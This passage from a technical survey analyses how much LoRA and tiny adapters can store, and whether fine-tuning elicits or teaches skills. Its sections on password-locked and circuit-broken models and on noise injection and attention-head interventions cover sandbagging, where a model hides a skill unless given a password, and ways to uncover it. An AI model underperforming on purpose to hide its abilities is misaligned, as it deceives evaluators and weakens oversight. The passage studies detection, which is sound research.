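The 2025 experiments by Thinking Machines also narrowed the 2024 conclusion to datasets that exceed the adapter's capacity. Even on those datasets, low-rank adapters kept learning, though less efficiently, and didn't level off at a fixed loss.

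### How many facts fit in a given rank

A large collection of facts can exceed an adapter's capacity because one fact usually gives little help in predicting the next. Knowing one person's phone number doesn't reveal anyone else's, so the space needed grows with the number of people. With a style or strategy, the same rule applies to every answer, so an adapter that makes a model write in short sentences needs no more space for a million prompts than for ten.

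Even a major change of strategy may therefore fit in a small adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length through RL, and Thinking Machines calculates that it trained on 5.3 million scored answers. At one bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, fewer than the number of parameters in a low-rank adapter. The company predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result.

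The rank needed for a given number of facts can be estimated with

r ≥ N · b / (c · p)

where N is the number of facts, b is the number of bits in each, c is the number of bits the adapter stores per parameter, and p is the number of trained parameters that each unit of rank adds. For adapters on all of Llama-2-7B's layer matrices, p is about 2.5 million. Taking c as 2, the low end of what Tan and colleagues measured for LoRA, each unit of rank stores about 5 million bits.

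Suppose each fact is a random ten-digit phone number for a named person. The question includes the name, so the adapter only has to store the number, which takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits.

| Facts | Total bits | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 33 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 332 million | 67 |
| 100 million | 3.3 billion | 665 |

The same formula gives a rough limit for continued pretraining. Thinking Machines put the usual loss on language-model datasets at around one bit per token, so 20 billion tokens contain up to about 20 billion bits. Storing all of them would take a rank of about 4,000, and at that rank LoRA trains more parameters than the adapted matrices contain. The rank-256 adapter could hold about 1.3 billion bits, or a fifteenth of the total. The 20-billion-bit total overstates what the model needs to learn, since most of those bits are details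 that won't help it write other programs.

Limited adapter capacity can't explain every shortfall in the 2024 study. After training on 1 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning already led the rank-256 adapter by 17.2% to 14.3%, although the adapter could have held all the information in that text, which was no more than about 1 billion bits. In instruction tuning on mathematics, the rank-16 adapter could hold about 80 million bits, well over the 30 million in the compressed MetaMath data, but it still finished six points behind full fine-tuning. In both cases, slow learning or poor settings are more likely causes.

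### Random identifiers

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MoRA* that low-rank updates can easily draw on a model's existing knowledge but struggle to add to it. To test this with answers the model could not have already learned, they generated 10,000 pairs of random 32-digit hexadecimal identifiers and trained Llama-2-7B to give the second identifier in a pair when it received the first.

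They also tested MoRA, their own alternative to LoRA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 parameters. MoRA puts the same number of parameters in a single square matrix with 256 rows and columns. Fixed operations shrink the input to fit this matrix and expand its output again, so the update can have a much higher rank. The table gives the percentage of characters each method got right.

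| Method | 300 steps | 500 steps | 700 steps | 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 54.2 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 8 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 87.4 | 100 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 9.9 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |
| MoRA, same size as rank 256 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows a difference in learning speed between LoRA and full fine-tuning, although they concluded that LoRA's low rank restricts its capacity to store new information. The rank-8 adapter has about 20 million parameters and could hold roughly 40 million bits, while the answers contain at most 1.28 million bits (10,000 × 32 × 4). The adapter was also still improving rapidly near the end of training, which lasted about 1,000 steps. Each step used 1,000 pairs, and large batches can slow LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

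The shape of the update also mattered in continued pretraining. On financial tasks, rank-8 LoRA scored 64.0%, MoRA with the same number of trained parameters scored 67.1%, and full fine-tuning scored 69.6%. MoRA thus closed more than half of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The improvement was smaller on biomedical tasks, where LoRA scored 52.3%, MoRA 53.3%, and full fine-tuning 56.4%.

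### Facts the model didn't know

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) wrote 21,036 questions about ordinary facts from DBpedia, a public database, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with several different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained rank-one adapters for the model's feedforward matrices on up to 3,000 unknown facts.

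The adapters learned every fact in a set of 500 and 98% of the facts in a set of 3,000. Adding ten rewordings of each question to the training data raised the figure for 3,000 to 99%. Adding ten facts the model already knew for each new one lowered it to 48% after the same number of passes through the data.

These results are a counterexample to the usual inference that a model already had a skill if a small adapter can bring it out. The untuned model scored zero on the 3,000 facts because the researchers had chosen facts it got wrong. Full fine-tuning could score at most 100%, so the rank-one adapter closed at least 98% of the gap between the untuned and fully fine-tuned models. It did so by learning answers that the model had not given under any prompt. The adapter had about 1.8 million trained parameters, or roughly 600 per fact.

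The original model may already have known some of the facts classed as unknown. It refused to answer 3,189 of the questions, and the adapters almost eliminated refusals. After training on 100 facts, the model consistently got 185 facts right that it had never got right before, so at least 85 of these were not among the 100 it was trained on. About a fifth of the 185 were questions it had previously refused. But even if the original model had known the answer to every question it refused, that would account for at most 22% of the facts classed as unknown.

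Training on new facts also damaged existing knowledge. Pletenev and colleagues sorted facts by whether the model got them right always, sometimes or never. After training on 3,000 facts, 22% moved to a better category and 24% to a worse one. Training on ten facts moved 2% up and 25% down, so the damage did not come from a lack of capacity. Small training sets sometimes made the model overuse a few answers. One version trained on ten facts answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, thousands of times. Scores also fell on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

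Recall was much poorer in *User as Engram*, which suggests that the number of facts an adapter can learn in practice depends heavily on the data and training method, and may be far below the estimate based on its storage capacity.

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* shows how training can make an adapter's capacity look smaller than it is. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on fictional phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At each rank, recall fell sharply once the data passed a certain size. But the largest datasets in this test had 20,000 tokens, which would contain about 340,000 bits even if every token were random. A rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 10 million bits.

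Every run lasted 1,500 steps, so models made fewer passes over larger datasets. The researchers also set α equal to the rank, which may have limited learning at low ranks, as in the subliminal-learning experiments.

Another test compared one rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters, which had the same total number of trained parameters, on a phone book of 64,000 tokens. The single adapter reached its limit, but the eight small ones stayed accurate when each stored one part of the phone book and the system always picked the right adapter for the question. The single adapter was therefore not limited by its parameter count. If each small adapter also trained for 1,500 steps, as the published settings suggest, the eight together received eight times as much training as the single one.

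The format of the training data also mattered. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* tested Llama on 15 recent research papers and scored its answers from 0 to 10. Llama averaged 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers about each paper. Continued pretraining normally uses raw text, so a poor score afterwards may mean the model can't easily use what it read to answer questions.

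### Documents in a trained prefix

A frozen model can also take in whole documents through a prefix. When a model reads text, it stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces this record of a long document with a much shorter set of trained keys and values. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the document into chunks and have the model write questions and answers about each chunk.
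2. Give one copy of the frozen model the relevant chunk as ordinary text, and give another copy the trained prefix instead.
3. Adjust the prefix until the second copy's token probabilities are close to the first's.

On difficult long-document tests, these prefixes worked as well as putting the whole text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory. On MTOB, a test of translating a rare language from a grammar book, they extended the length of text the model could use from 128,000 to 484,000 tokens. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which applies the method to large document collections, reports a usual compression of 10 to 100 times.

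The compression is relative to the model's own record of the text, which is very large. In Llama-3.1-8B, each position takes 65,536 numbers, so compressing 100,000 tokens by a factor of 100 leaves 1,000 positions and about 66 million trained numbers, about as many as in a rank-25 LoRA on all of the model's layer matrices. At one bit per token, the document contains about 100,000 bits, so the prefix has hundreds of trained numbers for every bit of text. The good results are evidence that a model can gain new knowledge while its weights are frozen, but they don't show that a tiny update is enough.

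### When a shortfall points to teaching

If a low-rank adapter falls short of full fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that training taught the model something new until the experimenter has ruled out slow learning and poor settings. One check is to raise the rank and search again for the best learning rate. If the shortfall shrinks steadily as the rank rises, limited capacity is a plausible cause. If it stays the same, something else is probably the cause. Training for longer shows whether the adapter is only learning more slowly.

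A more direct check is to train the same adapter on invented facts that contain as many bits as the real data could require. If the adapter learns them all, its storage capacity was not the limit. If it fails, the experimenter still has to rule out slow learning, because the rank-8 adapter in the identifier experiment did not finish learning even though it had about 30 times the space it needed.

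Poor settings can also hide LoRA's shortfall. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, found that LoRA often beat full fine-tuning, and suggested that its restricted update protects existing knowledge. But they used the same learning rate for every run, which probably put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 81.7% before fine-tuning, 71.1% with the best adapter and 56.3% after full fine-tuning. The gap-recovered formula gives 42% here, although both methods made the model worse.

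Even when an adapter falls short because of its limited capacity, the shortfall shows only that full fine-tuning stored more than the adapter could. The extra information may be unrelated to the skill being tested. Twenty billion tokens of Python contain many function names and comments, while HumanEval tests whether a model can write short functions. An adapter that uses its capacity to store those details may have less room for a small change that would have brought out a skill the model already had. Training the adapter on a few hundred worked programming problems would test for such a skill more directly, because they contain far less unrelated material.

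## Trials on models whose hidden skill is known

Most of the controls so far check for false positives, in which restricted fine-tuning produces a high score although the model had no latent skill. Invented languages and ciphers are useful negative cases for this. A test can also miss a skill that the model has, and measuring how often this happens requires models known to have a hidden skill.

False positives and false negatives both affect how reliable a test's results are. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a latent skill, and a test comes out positive for 35 of those 50 and for 20 of the 50 without it. Then 64% of positive results are correct (35 of 55), and a third of the models that test negative have the skill (15 of 45).

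Models with a known hidden skill also provide a better ceiling for calculating gap recovered. The ceiling is normally the full fine-tuning score, but full fine-tuning may miss part of what the model can do. If the experimenter can switch the skill on, they can measure the ceiling directly.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the skill without the password by fine-tuning the locked models on demonstrations of good answers.

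A single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving competition mathematics problems. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer conveys little and is easy to memorise. On all three tasks, the final score came close to the model's score with the password.

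Greenblatt and colleagues trained every parameter, so their results don't directly test restricted fine-tuning. The argument for elicitation is instead based on how little data they used. At about one bit per token, a 300-token program contains roughly 300 bits, far too few to teach programming.

Fine-tuning also restored skills that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the transfer between subjects was less consistent.

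The fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, shows that a test can miss part of a skill the model already has. Training on reference explanations raised the score quickly but left it well below the score with the password. Training on explanations written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought the score close to the one with the password.

### Weak demonstrations and rewards

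Someone testing for an advanced skill may have no expert demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. An experimenter who treated the final score as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability.

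RL needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. In one method, the researchers had the model write many answers, trained it on the best ones, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors, provided the locked model sometimes succeeded by chance. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that rarely solved the problems. RL failed when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, because there were no successful answers to train on.

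The failures with RL show that a model can have a skill it almost never displays in its own samples. Li and Liu's definition of accessible support depends on the search method and budget. Under that definition, the skill would be inaccessible to this kind of RL, although one good demonstration might restore it.

### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering with added vectors on models with a hidden skill. They used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind they made with circuit-breaking, which interferes with the model's internal signals when the password is missing. The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock.

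On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access, and suggests that combining methods can improve results.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same two kinds of model. The table gives percentage scores for versions of a Mistral model.

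| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five worked examples | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 58.4 |

On the circuit-broken model, LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning, and both brought out a skill that the prompt did not. The usual inference, that such a match means the skill was latent, is correct here. On the password-locked model, LoRA beat full fine-tuning, but results with the prompt show that both fell at least 18 points short of what the model could do. An experimenter who compared only the two training methods would have seen LoRA recover more than 100% of the gap and might have concluded that it had brought out the model's full ability.

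Scores varied widely across five trials, so the exact differences are uncertain. Full fine-tuning came close to the ceiling in most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, so its low score here may be due to the training data or settings. The prompt's failure on the circuit-broken model may also be specific to that prompt, because Hofstätter and colleagues got prompting to work on such models. An experimenter should therefore try several methods and use the best score as the estimate of what the model can do.

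### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Training a locked model on Llama 7B's answers is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and found that the strong model, or student, could outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates why this is surprising with a student that has 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher with 70%, and reaches 75%, and suggests that the two models know different things.

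The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students much stronger than their teachers began to copy errors during the first pass through the data, which lowered the students' true accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in mathematics. Removing the wrong answers didn't fully solve it, because the remaining questions could be of lower quality.

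A restricted update may copy fewer errors because it has less room to store them. Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets a random 20% wrong. A student that already knows the right answers needs about 7,200 bits to record which labels are wrong:

10,000 × (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8) ≈ 7,200

At 2 bits per parameter, an update with fewer than about 3,600 trained parameters can't store every error. Using LoRA doesn't by itself prevent copying, because a rank-one adapter with 3 million parameters has far more capacity than this. Systematic errors need even less capacity. If the teacher marks every review containing "not" as negative, the student can learn this rule with a tiny update.

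Experiments with random wrong labels support the argument about storage. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* trained LoRA adapters of ranks 2 to 64 to sort news articles by topic. When many labels were replaced at random, ranks 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the training labels, while ranks 32 and 64 came close even with 40% wrong. A rank-8 adapter learned the correct labels before the wrong ones, so stopping training early can also help. With 30% of labels wrong, the best rank was about 8.

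These experiments used a small model, and a weaker model's mistakes are usually less random than the replaced labels. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that the limited capacity of small updates protects them from wrong labels but also makes it harder for them to learn from correct ones. A more direct experiment would train adapters of several sizes on the same labels from a weaker model and count how many of that model's errors each adapter repeated on new questions.

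A small or short update may also protect what the student already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which the student learned a difficult skill in pretraining and learns an easier, specialised one from the teacher. In this model, training for too long on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the difficult skill.

### Which errors the student inherits

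In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) work out how much of the teacher's error a student inherits. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression on each pretrained model's features. The teacher learns from n true labels with random noise of variance σ², then labels N new examples for the student.

The features of each model mostly lie in a small number of directions, d_w for the weak teacher and d_s for the strong student. A third number, d_sw, measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. The variance of a model's predictions, which is the part of its error that comes from noise in the labels, is

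teacher's variance = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) · d_w

student's variance = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) · [d_sw + (d_s / N) · (d_w − d_sw)]

The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the directions they share. It inherits only a fraction d_s/N of the variance in the teacher's other directions, because those errors act as random noise for the student and average out over many examples. For instance, a teacher might recognise a car's make from its shape and a student from its logo. The teacher's mistakes about shape would then have little to do with the logo, so the student could average them out.

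One of Dong and colleagues' synthetic experiments used d_s = 100 and d_w = 200. With these values, the formulas give the student's variance as a percentage of the teacher's:

| Overlap (d_sw) | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

More labels help only until the shared errors dominate. The measured errors in the synthetic experiments agreed with the theory. With the larger overlap, the student still beat its teacher but did worse than the same strong model trained directly on the n true labels.

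The researchers also used image models to estimate people's ages from photographs, pairing one student with five different teachers. When the student's features overlapped less with its teacher's, it tended to close more of the gap between that teacher and a strong model trained on true labels. Adding noise to the true labels increased the share of the gap that the student closed, as the theory predicts.

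If restricting an update reduced d_s, the student would inherit less of the error that it doesn't share with the teacher. With an overlap of 10 and 1,000 weak labels, halving d_s from 100 to 50 would cut the student's variance from 14.5% of the teacher's to 9.8%. With 10,000 labels, the same change would cut it only from 6.0% to 5.5%. Restriction therefore helps most when labels are scarce, and it reduces shared errors only if it also reduces the overlap.

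Dong and colleagues calculated d_s for the image models as the number of directions that account for 99% of the variation in a model's features. It is different from the rank of an adapter and from d90, the number of coordinates needed when training in a random subspace. Their main experiments varied the teacher, the overlap and the noise, but not adapter size. Removing directions could also remove features the task needs, which would add errors that the variance formula leaves out.

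The analysis also shows that a student can beat its teacher without already having the skill. The student may only have features that make the task easy to learn, and then average out the teacher's mistakes. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that weak-to-strong generalization can occur even in networks with random features. A gain over the teacher therefore needs the same random-weights control that a match with full fine-tuning needs.

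### How close to the surface the skill lies

Skills that researchers have hidden by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to restore. *Activation Flow* (2026) examined seven models locked with LoRA adapters, which made them give the letter after the correct one when a password was missing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the models scored 89% to 98% with the password and 0% to 3% without it, much lower than guessing would give. To be wrong so reliably, a locked model still has to work out the right answer, so restoring the skill only requires undoing the last step. With four options, specifying which shift to undo takes 2 bits.

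Even changes that contain no information about the task can weaken a lock. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added random noise to a Mistral 7B model with a LoRA lock. Scores without the password rose consistently across five seeds, but scores with it did not improve. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that a few of the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model on two of their four tasks. The locks also spread to subjects the researchers had not locked, which suggests the models had learned a general switch between good and bad answers.

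Prompts can hide a skill in a similarly shallow way. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer MMLU questions badly, then switched off a small share of their attention heads just before the answer. Switching off the heads whose connections with related heads had weakened most under the instruction recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

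A skill that pretraining left unexpressed may have no switch like the one in locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they usually trained their models specifically on the strong behaviour before hiding it, which may have made the models more inclined to show it than an ordinary pretrained model. Fine-tuning may therefore miss skills more often in ordinary models than in locked ones.

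As a harder test, the researchers trained small transformers with the lock from the start, instead of adding it to a finished model. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to a list of numbers, and without the password, half of the functions did nothing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning. That was still few demonstrations, but the models had only 18 million parameters, and their training data had shown the complete skill whenever the password was present. Ordinary pretraining text may contain only parts of a skill, and neither kind of lock tests whether fine-tuning can find a skill whose parts the model has never combined.

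## A worked case: thirteen parameters and school mathematics

An ordinary pretrained model has no password that reveals a hidden skill, so a claim that it had such a skill depends on the checks described so far. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* is a good case to examine because its update is so small. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and that only its style had to change.

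### How to train only 13 numbers

Ordinary LoRA can't get this small. Even at rank one, it trains about 2.5 million numbers in this model. LoRA-XS, a method from 2024, instead takes its directions from the pretrained matrix. It uses the singular value decomposition to find the matrix's r strongest parts, freezes them, and trains only how they mix:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

V holds the input directions, U holds the output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. R is an r × r matrix, so LoRA-XS trains r² numbers for each weight matrix, however large that weight matrix is.

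TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced, builds R from fixed random matrices:

R = t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ + … + tₘPₘ

Training changes only the numbers t₁ to tₘ. Suppose m is 1, r is 2, the two strengths are 10 and 6, and the first column of P₁ is (1, 0.5). Before training, an input of size 1 along the strongest input direction produces an output of 10 along the first output direction. With t₁ = 0.1, TinyLoRA adds 1 along that direction and 0.3 along the second. Doubling t₁ doubles both additions, but no value of t₁ changes their ratio. In this example, training therefore sets only the size and sign of a change whose shape is random.

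Several matrices can also share one number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total.

| Method | Trained numbers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, r = 2 | 784 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per matrix | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per 4 matrices | 49 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per 16 matrices | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, one number for all matrices | 1 |

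Morris and colleagues don't say how they grouped the matrices to get 13 numbers, but groups of 16 would fit, with four matrices in the last group. Groups of 16 would also give 16 numbers for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the size of the smallest update in their six-benchmark results for that model. They found that r = 2 worked best, and that sharing a number between neighbouring matrices of different types worked better than sharing it between matrices of the same type.

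### The results

The main experiment used three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. In RL, the model wrote four answers to each problem and earned a reward when its final answer exactly matched the dataset's. In SFT, it learned to reproduce the dataset's answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained numbers | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

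Training a single parameter with RL added about 4 points. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. The researchers averaged results over three random seeds and reported the best of seven learning rates at each size. They don't mention using separate problems to choose the learning rate, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and reached 85% with 500. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their full fine-tuning score.

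In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with RL on 8,523 of the hardest problems from the MATH training data and tested the models on six benchmarks. The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained numbers | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91% |
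| All | 55.2 | 100% |

The score falls slightly when the number of trained parameters rises from 13 to 49, and again from 392 to 6,272, so differences of half a point are probably noise. Two of the benchmarks are small: AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40. Together they account for nearly two-thirds of the gain from training 13 parameters. Without them, training 13 parameters recovers 53% of the gap and training 196 recovers 90%, so the result for 196 depends less on the choice of tests.

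### Which untuned model?

The first check is whether the comparison was fair, and the models' untuned GSM8K scores differ between experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76% in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second. In one experiment, training raised the 3-billion-parameter version's score by more than ten points to 70%, so it started below 60%, but the six-benchmark table gives its untuned score as 76.0%.

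The Weekly Kaitchup's newsletter article *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, published the week the paper appeared, used the higher starting score and described the 13 parameters as raising it from around 88% to about 91%. It called the experiments "interesting but incomplete".

An independent study suggests a more serious problem. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of TinyLoRA and tested it on ten models. They measured the untuned scores of the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had further training. In the table, the columns marked "original" come from the 13-parameter paper and the others from the independent study, with the model always choosing the most likely token.

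| Benchmark | Original, "untuned Instruct" | Independent, untuned base | Original, 13 numbers | Independent, untuned Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 28.6 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 41.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
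| Average | 40.3 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 51.4 |

The original "untuned Instruct" scores are close to the base model's, except on Minerva Math. The scores after training 13 parameters are close to those of an Instruct model with no extra training. Morris and colleagues probably took the untuned and full fine-tuning scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a 2025 study that applied RL to base models. If they trained the Instruct model themselves, as they report, the table compares restricted runs on the Instruct model with the starting point and full run of a base model.

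In that case, the 66% and 87% mostly measure the difference between the base model and the Instruct model. Training thirteen parameters may have added almost nothing on these benchmarks, and training 196 perhaps a couple of points. The evidence is circumstantial, because the two teams used different software and different limits on answer length. Running the untuned Instruct model in the original setup would settle the question and would take little compute.

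### How much of the gain is format?

The rise from 76% to 91% comes from a separate experiment, so the borrowed scores don't affect it. But in the independent tests, the same Instruct model scored 91.7% on GSM8K without training. Kulkarni and colleagues asked it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. If it didn't use a box, their grading program looked for the last mathematical expression in the answer. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between 76% and 91.7% is about 207 problems, slightly more than the 198 gained by training the 13 parameters.

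Most of the gain from training 13 numbers could therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the original grader expected. Random token sampling is an unlikely explanation, because Kulkarni and colleagues' Instruct model scored 90.9% even when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The 95% score with 120 numbers is harder to explain by format, since it is about three points above the best untuned score. After SFT, the model scored 83%, which is lower than it could score with a good prompt and no training.

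When Kulkarni and colleagues trained the Instruct model with RL, using up to 16 trainable parameters, GSM8K accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. This doesn't refute the original result, because they trained on harder problems from MATH rather than on GSM8K, shared every parameter across all the matrices, capped answers at 1,024 tokens and did not search for the best learning rate. They acknowledge that their scores may not match those from the best original settings.

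In their base-model results, training 16 numbers with RL raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.9% to 77.6% when the model sampled its tokens, but only from 88.0% to 88.5% when it always chose the most likely one. On problems like these, the answer built from the most likely tokens was usually right before training, and RL made the model give that answer more often when sampling. This is elicitation in a fairly plain sense, though the gain was mostly in reliability rather than in new problems solved.

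A tiny update can also fix a fault that has little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often got stuck repeating itself, and it scored 41.5% on GSM8K when it always chose the most likely token. Kulkarni and colleagues searched directly for values of two TinyLoRA numbers, without RL, and raised the score by 27.3 points on average. They attribute part of the gain to less repetition, and say that a change along a single TinyLoRA direction can stop the model repeating itself.

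### What fits in 208 bits

The second check is whether the update could have contained the skill. The 13 parameters hold 208 bits, or roughly 300 counting the choice of learning rate and a sentence of instructions. That is far too few to specify how to read English, plan a solution and do arithmetic. The random matrices can't supply these abilities either, because they were chosen without reference to mathematics.

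The case for step 2 is stronger here than for the rank-one adapters. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each give 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits of information. Thirteen parameters can store less than 1% of that, while a rank-one adapter can store all of it.

However, 208 bits are enough to encode an instruction such as "write out every step", "keep going for longer" or "put the answer in a box". So an update this small can't teach arithmetic from scratch, but it could teach a simple habit that makes the model's existing arithmetic more useful.

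Success with so few parameters is also partly luck, because a random direction may include a useful change in one model but not in another. Kulkarni and colleagues found that updates of up to four numbers changed the scores of the base versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. A rank-32 LoRA raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points. The failure of the tiny update therefore doesn't show that these models had nothing to elicit.

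The original results also give a reason not to treat the number of parameters as a measure of how much a model already knows. With 196 parameters, the general Qwen model recovered 87% of its gap, but a version trained on extra mathematics recovered only 29%, even though it presumably knew more of what the tests required. The 87% figure may be unreliable for the reasons above, but even the 29% figure shows that a model with more relevant knowledge can need a larger update.

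### Why RL works with fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to how clearly each method marks the useful part of its data. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "First" and half with "Let's", and the choice has no effect on whether they are right. Over many attempts, RL rewards both openings equally often, so their effects cancel out. If answers with intermediate steps are right more often, RL keeps pushing the model towards including them. Generating new answers in each pass strengthens this separation between useful and irrelevant features.

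SFT has no such signal, so it also has to fit the wording of each solution. With only 13 parameters to adjust, the values that best reproduce the wording may not be the ones that produce the most correct answers.

This explanation is plausible, but RL and SFT differed in the source of their training text as well as in the use of a reward. RL trained the model on its own answers, while SFT used answers from elsewhere, whose style may have suited the model less well. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on a model's own outputs. A better comparison would be to train the same 13 numbers with SFT on the model's own correct answers. If the score approached 91%, the source of the text would explain most of the difference, but if it stayed near 83%, the reward itself would matter more.

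Either way, RL and SFT started from the same model, so whatever ability was latent before RL was also latent before SFT. With 13 trained parameters, SFT brought out less of it than RL did, so the contrast doesn't show that RL elicits ability while SFT teaches it.

### Longer answers and familiar problems

During training on MATH, models with more trained parameters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that learning to write longer answers may take very few parameters and considerably improve performance in mathematics. If so, the update elicited the model's existing ability to work through a problem in more steps. But longer answers may instead be a side effect of solving harder problems. Prompting the untuned model to write equally long answers, or rewarding length alone in a training run, would help separate these explanations.

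Contamination is another possibility. GSM8K dates from 2021, and all six benchmarks were public before Qwen2.5's technical report appeared in December 2024. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining, and cite *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues that links unreliable RL results to data contamination. Contamination might explain why Qwen responds to smaller updates than Llama does, but so could differences in architecture or training. The Weekly Kaitchup considers this difference between the models unexplained.

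Thirteen parameters can't store the answers to 1,319 problems, so the model didn't memorise the test during fine-tuning. But it could have memorised answers in pretraining, and even a tiny update could help it recall them. An experimenter could check for this by giving the model the first half of each test problem and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word.

### The missing controls

Morris and colleagues set out to find how small an update could be, and did not report most of the controls needed to show what was latent. The most useful additions would be:

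- **The best untuned score.** Give the same Instruct model a good prompt and a lenient grader, then measure what training adds.
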